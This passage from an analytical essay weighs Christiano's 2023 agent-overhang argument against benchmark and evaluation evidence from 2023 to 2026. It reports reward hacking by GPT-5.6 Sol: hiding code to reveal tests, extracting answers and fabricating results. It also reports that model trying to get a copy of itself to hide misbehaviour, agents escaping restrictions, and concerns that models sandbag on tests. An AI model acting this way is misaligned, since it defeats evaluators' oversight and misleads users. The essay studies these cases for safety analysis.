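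ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
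|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning off, Astra in the adapter beat its best Standard result by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

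An earlier experiment helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its finding.

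Changing two settings made a seemingly mediocre model do very well, but this fits the overhang argument only superficially. OpenAI already trained its models with these features and used them in ChatGPT and Codex, so its customers had the benefit before the features were turned on in the test. ARC Prize had deliberately kept its harness simple so that it could compare models from different companies on equal terms.

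The ARC-AGI-3 results therefore mostly show a gap between a plain agent built for testing and agents that people were already using. They are strong evidence that the wrong harness can make a model look much weaker than it is, but they don't show that better scaffolding would have made OpenAI's own products much more capable.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of baseline explains a lot of the disagreement. Almost any scaffold looks good compared with one that loses the model's memory or cuts off its replies, but much less good compared with a simple loop that works. Liu and Han cite a study in which five harnesses around the same model differed by 27.4 points, and one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Much of the apparent difference between designs may therefore come from how carefully somebody installed each harness.

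How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. An agent playing an unfamiliar game has to remember what it learned many moves ago, while losing its notes probably matters less to an agent repairing software, which can usually read the files again. No scaffold can help much if the model already succeeds every time. Starace had predicted that planning first would help on tasks with attached files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 already answered all such questions at the harder level correctly with ReAct.

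How much a harness helps a model depends partly on the model's training. Liu and Han mention a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to work with its earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removed that reasoning probably hurt it more than it would have hurt a model without that training. Such cases make it hard to separate the effects of scaffolding from those of post-training. If the largest gains come from training a model and its harness together, the companies that train the models control most of the overhang, and an independent developer in 2023 could have used up little of it.

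### What a null result rules out

Most of these experiments compare one existing scaffold with another, so they do not measure how far either is from the best possible agent. If Claude Code, Codex and ReAct all lack the same good idea, they can score alike even if that idea would add a lot. Similarly, someone who tested ten prompts without chain of thought on an early language model might have found no difference and wrongly concluded that prompts did not matter.

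The null results are still evidence against a large stock of easy improvements. Christiano's argument was about gains that a modest investment would quickly find, and by 2026 several companies, open-source projects and testers had been looking for them. If one of their scaffolds had doubled a strong model's success rate on ordinary software tasks, Liu and Han would almost certainly have detected the improvement on their larger set. Results on those tasks may be less informative about longer and less structured work, such as running a business, where better planning and memory could matter more.

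Experiments in 2026 are weaker evidence about 2023. Similar scores across scaffolds could mean that scaffolding never had much to add, that developers had already used up the easy gains, or that post-training had taught models to plan and check their work without a program telling them to. The overhang argument fails in the first case, but in the other two there was a gap, and it closed before models became much stronger. The best evidence on the earlier period is METR's experiment of March 2024. It put the gain from scaffolding at 8 points over a basic loop, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, on a model that OpenAI had already spent months improving.

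## What happened between 2023 and 2026

Agents became useful after 2023, mostly because companies trained models to plan and use tools themselves, which Christiano had expected to add little. The programs around the models mattered less than many people in the 2023 debate had assumed. Events since 2023 also allow a partial check of his argument, which depended on progress slowing later and on people using that later time better than they would have used 2023.

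### From programmed steps to trained agents

Auto-GPT's code determined how GPT-4 worked, from the six fields of every reply to the queue of tasks. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents, calls such a design a pipeline. It uses π for a model's policy, the rule by which the model picks an action in a given situation. In a pipeline, the agent's action is f(π), where f stands for the steps and prompts people have written around the model. In what the survey calls a model-native agent, f disappears and the agent's policy is π. This is an idealisation, because some program still has to run the model's commands and return the results. But the model now decides when to search, change its plan and stop.

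Developers could not easily train agents by imitation, because it requires recorded examples of complete tasks. Someone writing a market report runs dozens of searches and abandons many of them, and almost nobody records all of this. Sang and colleagues consider such records prohibitively expensive to produce and often infeasible. Training on human ratings mostly improved single replies rather than long series of actions, so it did not solve the problem either.

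Reinforcement learning on outcomes needs only a way to check the final result, so nobody has to show the model how to do the task. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored against the group's average. Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a bug and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely.

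OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and Sang and colleagues treat it as the first model to learn planning through large-scale reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 with a technical report showing that rewards for correct results were enough to train reasoning. OpenAI's o3, released that April, also learned when to call tools. "Deep research" agents, which search the web at length and then write a report, illustrate the shift to learned planning. Google's first version managed its searches with an engineered pipeline, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned a version of o3 to plan the whole investigation.

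By 2026, OpenAI also credited its progress to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The company mentions the Codex harness mainly as a source of speed, saying that a harness update and the more efficient model together made browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast. The announcement is advertising and does not separate the contributions, but it fits the experiments in which scaffolding added little to a working basic loop.

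There seems to have been an overhang in 2023, but much of it was in post-training. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant who doubted that scaffolding mattered much wrote that the rise of reasoning models had persuaded them of this. It is plausible because a laboratory that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can raise that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, by giving reinforcement learning half of the total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total training compute. According to another participant, xAI had reached roughly this point with Grok 4 in 2025, having spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the initial training.

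This is the pattern Christiano described, but only laboratories could have used up this stock early, by training weaker models in the same way. It is unclear how much they would have gained, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success. If all eight attempts at the bug fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Technical limits, rather than neglect, may therefore explain some of the delay.

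### Whether progress slowed down

If early work on agents used up easy improvements, later progress should have been slower than it would otherwise have been. Measured progress became faster. In January, METR (2026) revised its time horizon estimates, adding longer tasks and removing or correcting flawed ones. The table shows how many days the best models' 50% time horizon took to double.

| Period | Earlier tasks (170) | Revised tasks (228) |
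|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the revised tasks, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 release of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 90 times as long.

Both sets of tasks show an acceleration, but its size depends on the choice of tasks. The revision lowered the estimate for that release of GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which overlaps with the interval from the earlier tasks. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

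Measurement soon became harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even the revised set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them cannot show that progress has slowed.

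A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. METR used this version in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work at the company. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

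The acceleration is less clear across the industry. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got a factor of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under different choices of analysis. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Zvi adds that the released models alone could still fit a steady trend with a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

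Results from ordinary work are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

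Naam's objection is strongest at that high standard of reliability. At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures still show fast growth in the length of tasks its agents can complete. In October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. But if Astra completes METR tasks a working week long half the time, and OpenAI's agents complete two-to-four-hour research tasks slightly less than half the time, the task length on METR's benchmark is more than ten times as high.

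### Why the acceleration settles little

Faster progress does not by itself show that Christiano was wrong, because measuring clawback requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the early work on agents. Suppose that work had put AI 30 days ahead by the start of 2024, and that the time horizon then doubled every 89 days for two years. If clawback was 0.5, a world without the work would have started 30 days behind and finished 15 days behind, which would have required a doubling time of about 87 days. If clawback was 0, the doubling time in that world would also have been 89 days. If clawback was −0.5, meaning that the early lead grew, it would have been about 91 days.

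The doubling times in these cases differ by four days, whereas METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 54 days wide. Even a perfect record of what happened would not be enough to tell the cases apart without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The same problem applies to the critics' prediction that successful agents would attract money and talent. Both flowed into AI after 2023, but chatbots and larger models were attracting them anyway.

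According to Zvi's account of the report, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. With considerable uncertainty, it attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Bot Mutiny gives METR's guess for the AI share as about 80%. If that is roughly right, better agents now help produce their successors, as critics had described in 2023. This could make clawback negative for work on agents in 2026. It is less relevant to work in 2023, because Auto-GPT was of little use to anyone training a model.

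The evidence for this feedback is still indirect. METR's earlier experiments found that early-2025 AI models slowed down experienced open-source developers. Its *Progress Report* says that newer models seem to speed developers up, but that the experiment no longer works properly because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, to avoid working without it. At Anthropic, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The overall pace of progress had only doubled, so either the estimates were much too high or most of the extra work did not lead to better models.

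A future slowdown would be somewhat more useful as evidence. One analyst expected in early 2026 that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute spending. This applies the overhang argument to training, because the easy expansion ends when the neglected activity is no longer small. A slowdown at that point would make a limited stock of gains more credible, but continued fast growth would not rule one out, since AI's own contribution to research could have replaced the exhausted gains.

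### Grading the forecasts of 2023

In the comments on Christiano's post, he and Oliver Habryka disagreed about the direction of agent development, and both were willing to consider bets. Their forecasts were informal, so the grades below involve judgement.

| Forecast in 2023 | Made by | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between immediate answers and answers with written reasoning or tools will widen | Christiano | Mostly right |
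| Splitting a task among processes that see only part of the material will help about as much as chain of thought (50% chance) | Christiano | Probably not |
| End-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
| Models trained end to end will keep using steps that look comprehensible | Christiano | Mostly right so far |
| Agents could reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking | Christiano | Mostly wrong |
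| End-to-end training will make a big difference | Habryka | Right |
| Written reasoning will become a less faithful record | Habryka | Unsettled |

Christiano was right that reasoning and tools would matter more, since laboratories built o1 and its successors around them. But he expected the gain to come from models that copied how people think and work, with little help from training on results. Habryka was right on their main disagreement, because reinforcement learning made long reasoning and independent tool use effective.

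Splitting up tasks has helped less. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that gives parts of the work to subagents. This mode removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures, but chain of thought helped far more on many mathematics problems. The single model was already close to the maximum score, so splitting up tasks may help more on harder work.

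### Useful agents and reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Christiano wrote in 2023 that language model agents appeared able to reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking occurred. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct agent.

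METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

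OpenAI acknowledged the problem. R&D World quotes the company's own documentation, which mentions cases of the model cheating and "fabricating research results". The problem continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which Zvi wrote in November, describes that model as very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one writer's summary of users' reactions, not a measurement.

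Agents were already useful by then, so Christiano's forecast partly depends on what "human-level" means. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The agents were not yet as capable as a human researcher, and serious reward hacking had already appeared.

Christiano's explanation has held up better than the forecast. He argued that an agent like Auto-GPT chooses steps that a person would approve of, so nobody has to give it a measurable goal that it could exploit. Companies then trained agents on measurable goals, such as passing a set of tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a goal of this kind. The forecast about agents built from readable steps was never properly tested, because such agents did not become the leading ones.

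Habryka also expected trained agents to be hard to audit. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol only partly supports him. OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and had avoided training the model to make that reasoning look better. METR found the misbehaviour fairly overt and thought that, since it had been detected, OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. But OpenAI had also reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, this might mean only that it had learned to avoid detection.

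### The 2025 dispute over whether an overhang exists

By 2025, discussion of overhang had moved from agents to AI models in general. That year, a LessWrong writer who had studied open-source models at the company Conjecture argued that AI was probably in an overhang because companies were moving to the next generation of models before learning what the current one could do. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after its release, and the writer saw no reason to think newer models were different. The writer proposed comparing this situation with a world in which companies started on a new model only after getting everything they could out of the old one.

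The writer considered this dangerous because many safety plans assume that tests show roughly what a model can do. If a company promises to stop at a certain level of ability, its models may have passed that level long before anyone finds out. People also tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist, so the writer expected them to underestimate the gap between test results and actual ability. Studying the gap would not easily solve the problem, because techniques that bring out more ability in weak models would probably work on stronger ones too.

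Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out much more of what models could easily do, at least on the kinds of task used in training. He accepted that models might be underperforming on messier work, where success is hard to check. But he thought one could put a rough limit on this shortfall by assuming a model could do as well on messy tasks as on the ones it had trained for.

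Greenblatt also considered the effect of spending far more on computing power for each answer, perhaps as much as a human worker's wages. He thought this might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but at a somewhat impractical cost. He allowed that a gap could still exist. For example, a determined effort might make existing models considerably more helpful to someone developing a biological weapon, which would make freely downloadable models more dangerous than they seemed.

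One participant thought that agents in experiments such as running a small shop made many errors because few people had worked on their scaffolding or trained models for the job, and saw far fewer of these errors in Claude Code, which had received much more of both. Another said that models often failed for reasons that looked like a lack of intelligence, such as being unable to follow unfamiliar code, and asked for an example of a useful task that better elicitation would make possible. The post's author replied that failing to name one was weak evidence that none existed, because in three years people would know much more about how to use the same models.

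The author's reply cannot be tested in advance, but another participant asked a question that can be tested afterwards, which is whether the best model of a year ago, with all the techniques now known, matches the best model of today. Most of the progress since GPT-4 seems to have come from training new models, which suggests that the older model usually does not match the newer one. This is evidence against a very large gap in scaffolding, but weaker evidence against a gap in post-training, since few people apply the newest training methods to an old model at full scale.

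Greenblatt's limit also became less reassuring in 2026. Reinforcement learning had enabled models to do checkable tasks that take about a working week, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of real research tasks that take two to four hours. If a model could in principle do as well on real research tasks as on checkable ones, the gap could be more than tenfold. Much of the difference probably reflects the greater difficulty of real research, so the true gap should be well below that limit.

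METR's November results suggest that the remaining part would be hard to close. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. If somebody found a quick way to check, ability could rise suddenly on models that are already strong. Such a jump would depend on an idea, as in a software overhang, and more money for agents in 2023 would probably not have produced that idea much sooner.

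The participants in 2025 therefore disagreed partly because they had different gaps in mind. The post acknowledged that the gap had grown in some respects, as companies raced ahead, and shrunk in others, as people found the easiest improvements. Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, which supports the claim that a careless test can miss a great deal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers pointed to the special harness as a reason to doubt the higher score. For a safety test, however, the lower score is more misleading.

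One contributor suggested that current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced model, and that they might fail gradually rather than all at once. The gap between a model's abilities and what elicitation reveals would then grow even without neglect. Greenblatt's reply did not cover this possibility. A model that recognises a test could perform below its ability without any obvious sign of deceit. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test it was taking, but that model was trying to score higher.

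### Whether preparation grew with capability

Christiano valued later days more highly because he expected technical research and government action to increase as AI became visibly dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents escaped their restrictions and attacked outside systems, and these incidents tested both expectations.

OpenAI and Anthropic each responded by pausing some of their training that summer. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that the documented working time of its safety and alignment researchers grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and that it grew significantly faster after the July incident. The company also built a test of whether a model exceeds its instructions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48%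 of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

This resembles what Christiano had predicted, since researchers were studying a failure in a controlled setting, on a system closely related to the one that had failed. His figure of 2 for the value of a later day in technical research looks reasonable on this evidence. However, doubling the working hours may produce less than twice as much useful research, and a score of zero shows only that Astra passed this particular test. Soon afterwards, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science. By late November users had GPT-6.2, which showed the reward hacking that Zvi describes.

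Outsiders also gained more access. METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this project began before the company separately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Such access would have been of limited use in 2023, when there was much less internal acceleration to measure. Anthropic could still decide what METR published, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

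The political response was weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. ETV Bharat notes that Trump's administration had encouraged companies to police themselves. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House that month was voluntary. Christiano had expected the value of a day of policy work to double several more times after 2023. Public attention grew and company leaders became more willing to discuss a slowdown, but a later day of policy work is worth more only if governments eventually turn that attention into rules.

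In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A few months later it paused some training anyway, which shows that a company can react to danger without having promised to. But without a promise, the decision depends on what the company's leaders think at the time, when competitors are close behind and a promise would be most useful.

Christiano's claim that faster research leaves the trade unchanged holds only if AI helps safety research as much as capability research. METR's November results suggest the benefits may be unequal. Designing good tests of AI ability is an important part of safety work. The models' test designs were useless to METR's staff, while AI seemed to be speeding up capability research at Anthropic.

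Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast. A later day is then worth 1.3 times as much as before, but clawback is half as large, so their product falls by 35%. In Christiano's central case, each day of speed-up would lose about a third of a day instead of breaking even. The figure of 1.3 is invented, and one failed exercise in test design is too little evidence for it. Models may be much more helpful with other safety work, such as searching transcripts for signs of cheating.

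METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, late 2026 may already be part of the valuable later period that Christiano wanted to lengthen. Speeding up agents now would then shorten that period in the hope of gaining later time of only about the same value.

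## The case for publishing what agents can do

Christiano concludes in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that if speeding up language model agents does little harm, the people who test agents lose the main reason for keeping their findings secret. If his central guess about clawback is right, a report that helps developers build better agents does almost no harm, apart from the effect of any money it attracts to AI in general.

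He wanted ARC Evals to be able to share its test tasks, its methods, the results for particular agents, and descriptions of what those agents did well and badly. He also wanted it to be able to share small improvements in agent design when a report could hardly explain the results without revealing them. For example, if evaluators report that an agent failed to rent a server, readers need to know which tools it had to judge the failure, but describing those tools also helps anyone who wants to build a similar agent.

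Christiano believes that publishing information about what AI systems can do, whether or not they are agents, reduces risk even when it speeds up AI development.

### How underestimating models causes harm

A company protecting a model against theft first needs an idea of what a thief could do with it. If its staff think the model can only draft emails, they will not pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service. Christiano argues that estimates of capability dominate these security decisions, and that companies that underestimate their systems will invest too little in precautions.

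Even a cautious company can make this mistake. Its staff may trust good behaviour during tests too much because they assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use, or cannot get around human control. The first assumption now looks unsafe, since METR found GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test it was taking.

Christiano expected governments to rely on reported evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless something dramatic happened, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He thought this evidence would matter more for policy than for investment or for researchers' interest in the field. Clearer evidence would make reckless policies harder to defend.

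One reader added that secrecy can leave safety researchers worse informed than the people building AI, who discuss the same ideas openly. Some safety researchers had expected agents like AgentGPT, but the agents surprised many others. The reader still favoured keeping most secrecy policies unchanged.

Christiano expected the benefit to be largest over the following few years, when most of the risk came from surprise. He thought dangerous capabilities would later become obvious anyway. He also thought people with very different views should value the information. Scientists generally presume that accurate measurement reduces risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI, describes disasters in which people wildly underestimate their systems, though Christiano thought he would still oppose sharing the information.

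All of this assumes that publication makes people's beliefs more accurate. METR's chart of time horizons, the best-known publication of this kind, is a mixed example. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that the chart did much to create the impression of accelerating progress, especially through its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and its staff publicly warned that the measurement was extremely noisy. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that error comes from the forecasters who extended the chart. But the example shows that careful results can leave readers with an exaggerated idea of what agents do in practice, which may encourage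 both caution and investment.

### Two guesses and what they imply

Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent", though he said this was hard to quantify because it is hard to measure how much anyone's understanding has increased. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration. Both numbers are judgements that aren't based on data.

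Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and better understanding cuts it by a fifth, to 8%. At Christiano's ratio, acceleration adds back 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so the final risk is 8.2% to 8.4%. A single report would achieve only a tiny part of that reduction, because his figure covers all realistic improvements in understanding. So the ratio is more useful than the total to an organisation deciding whether to publish one report.

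The ratio seems to leave plenty of room for error. Even at the ratio's lower end, sharing would still do as much good as harm if the benefit were only a fifth of what Christiano supposed. But part of this margin depends on the overhang argument, which is one of his reasons for expecting little harm.

Under the earlier formula, a day of speed-up is equivalent to losing 1 − cv present days, where c is the clawback and v is the value of a later day. If cv is 0.5 for AI investment in general, the loss is half a day. Someone who rejects the overhang argument and sets c to zero counts a full day, which lowers the ratio from 5–10 to 2.5–5. If cv is 0.8, the same change lowers the ratio to 1–2, and the case for publishing becomes fairly close. Christiano gives no value of cv for investment in general, so his estimate of the loss could depend on the overhang argument a little or a great deal.

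### Does publication add much speed?

Christiano expected little extra speed, partly because each new enthusiast adds less than the last. This was reasonable in 2023, at least in the short run. He expected policy to respond differently, because governments and AI companies' own policymakers are more sensitive to consensus and clear evidence. That expectation has proved less accurate, since the main American response in 2026 was a voluntary accord.

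He also argued that published results mostly inform outsiders. The people who work with language models every day are most responsible for speeding up progress, and they already have a good sense of what the models can do. The METR chart supports this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, describing METR's benchmark as "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

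But investors are outsiders too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying the chart closely, and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to continue its upward trend. In *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, the author suspects that the chart influenced significant investment decisions, but relies on anecdotes and has not been in any boardrooms.

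This evidence is weak, because AI companies also had products to sell and rivals to beat, and might have spent nearly as much without the chart. But even if the chart accounted for only 1% of $300 billion in spending, that would be $3 billion. Christiano's observation about who learns most is probably right, but it does not show that publishing does little harm. In a later forum discussion of capability benchmarks, one participant pointed out that a test designed to convince sceptics that AI is dangerous will also help AI companies persuade sceptical investors.

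Christiano believed that language models had improved mainly through scale and general gains in efficiency, and that researchers had not needed a detailed picture of what the models could and could not do. Publishing one would therefore do little to improve their research. This argument has become less convincing since companies began training agents on whole tasks with checkable results, because a published benchmark for agents supplies some such tasks, or at least a pattern for making more.

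Defenders of benchmarks reply that laboratories already have internal tests, so public ones mainly help everyone else. They also argue that test tasks cover too little of a field to be very useful for training. Both replies seem fair for large companies. Publication can also spoil later measurements. The post on gaming the METR plot points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A laboratory could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

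Christiano's last reason was that others would find most general ideas about agents anyway. He cited the independent discoveries of chain of thought after GPT-3's release and said that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. These examples are real, but they come from ideas that people did rediscover, so they would not include an idea that only one group had and kept quiet about.

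Even if others rediscover a method, it may not be widely used until much later. Chain of thought, for instance, caught on long after people first discovered it, and a clear report that a method works can shorten such a delay. The harm this could do depends on how good the evaluators' methods are. METR's later results are reassuring because its most elaborate agent did only slightly better than a basic loop, so a rival who copied it would have gained little.

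### Deciding what to share

One reader of Christiano's post was much less sure than he was that faster progress on agents was harmless, but agreed with his points about understanding. The reader thought these points justified sharing a substantial amount about what models can do, with great care over anything that might reveal how to build better ones. Christiano replied that a person could accept this kind of disclosure for either of two independent reasons, because they favoured sharing information about capabilities in general or because they favoured certain improvements to agents.

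He added that the sections on understanding were probably more important and perhaps should have come first. Habryka accepted one part without the other. He disputed Christiano's claim that better agents were good for safety, but he still thought sharing information about language models' capabilities was good overall.

Another reader drew a simple rule from Christiano's post in a short review on the same page. Under this rule, it is bad to share techniques for training the underlying models but good to share evaluations and their results. Sharing scaffolding, prompting and post-training methods that bring out more ability is fine or even good, provided the methods do not rely on more reasoning that people cannot inspect.

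The rule is clear about results but harder to apply to methods. Some of the largest gains after 2023 came from post-training, much of it reinforcement learning on outcomes. The condition about inspectable reasoning would probably rule out publishing such work, but someone who remembered only that post-training was fine would publish it. People also disagree about scaffolding. One researcher, who was later testing whether models could do science, was comfortable using worked examples and ordinary fine-tuning. But the researcher felt that repeatedly improving the scaffold was more like advancing capabilities than measuring them, and especially did not want to publish those improvements.

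A critic of METR and similar groups later described a dilemma. If evaluators draw out a model's abilities poorly, they create false confidence, and if they do it well, they are publicly researching how to make models more capable. The dilemma is less severe if good elicitation requires only a simple loop, as METR's experiments suggest. It would become more severe if somebody found a method that helped a great deal. One of Christiano's readers also raised this possibility and thought evaluators should keep sharing for now but reconsider if an analysis ever led to much stronger models.

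The reader who supported disclosure without accepting the argument about agents also worried that laboratories might compete for the best result on ARC's tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all the models, without naming the model that achieved it. The public would then know what AI could do, but no company could advertise a win. The worry was reasonable, since the Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores.

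Such competition makes secrecy preferable only in some races. In one mathematical model of competing developers, revealing capabilities is safer than hiding them unless extra investment in capability is very likely to decide the winner. Secrecy can also hinder a government that wants to act on a dangerous result, because the government needs to know which company's model produced it.

Publishing methods also lets outsiders find mistakes. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) lists this among the benefits, along with getting suggestions for improvement and letting other laboratories adopt the same tests. It warns that some evaluations, especially those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, contain dangerous information. Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 does not cover that danger, since he compared the benefits only with the harm from faster AI progress.

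### A survey about acceleration

Christiano thought small groups should not act alone against the consensus estimate of a risk. He believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing information about capabilities. He thought most effective altruists possibly did too, though he expected them to be among the most sceptical. He had no survey to cite for this when he published the post, and he would have become more doubtful if he had learned that most people in a relevant community opposed sharing.

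A few weeks later, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, asked a related question. Cotra wanted to launch two calls for research. One would fund benchmarks that measure how well language model agents do difficult real-world tasks, and the other would fund broader studies and forecasts of what language models can do and how they affect the world.

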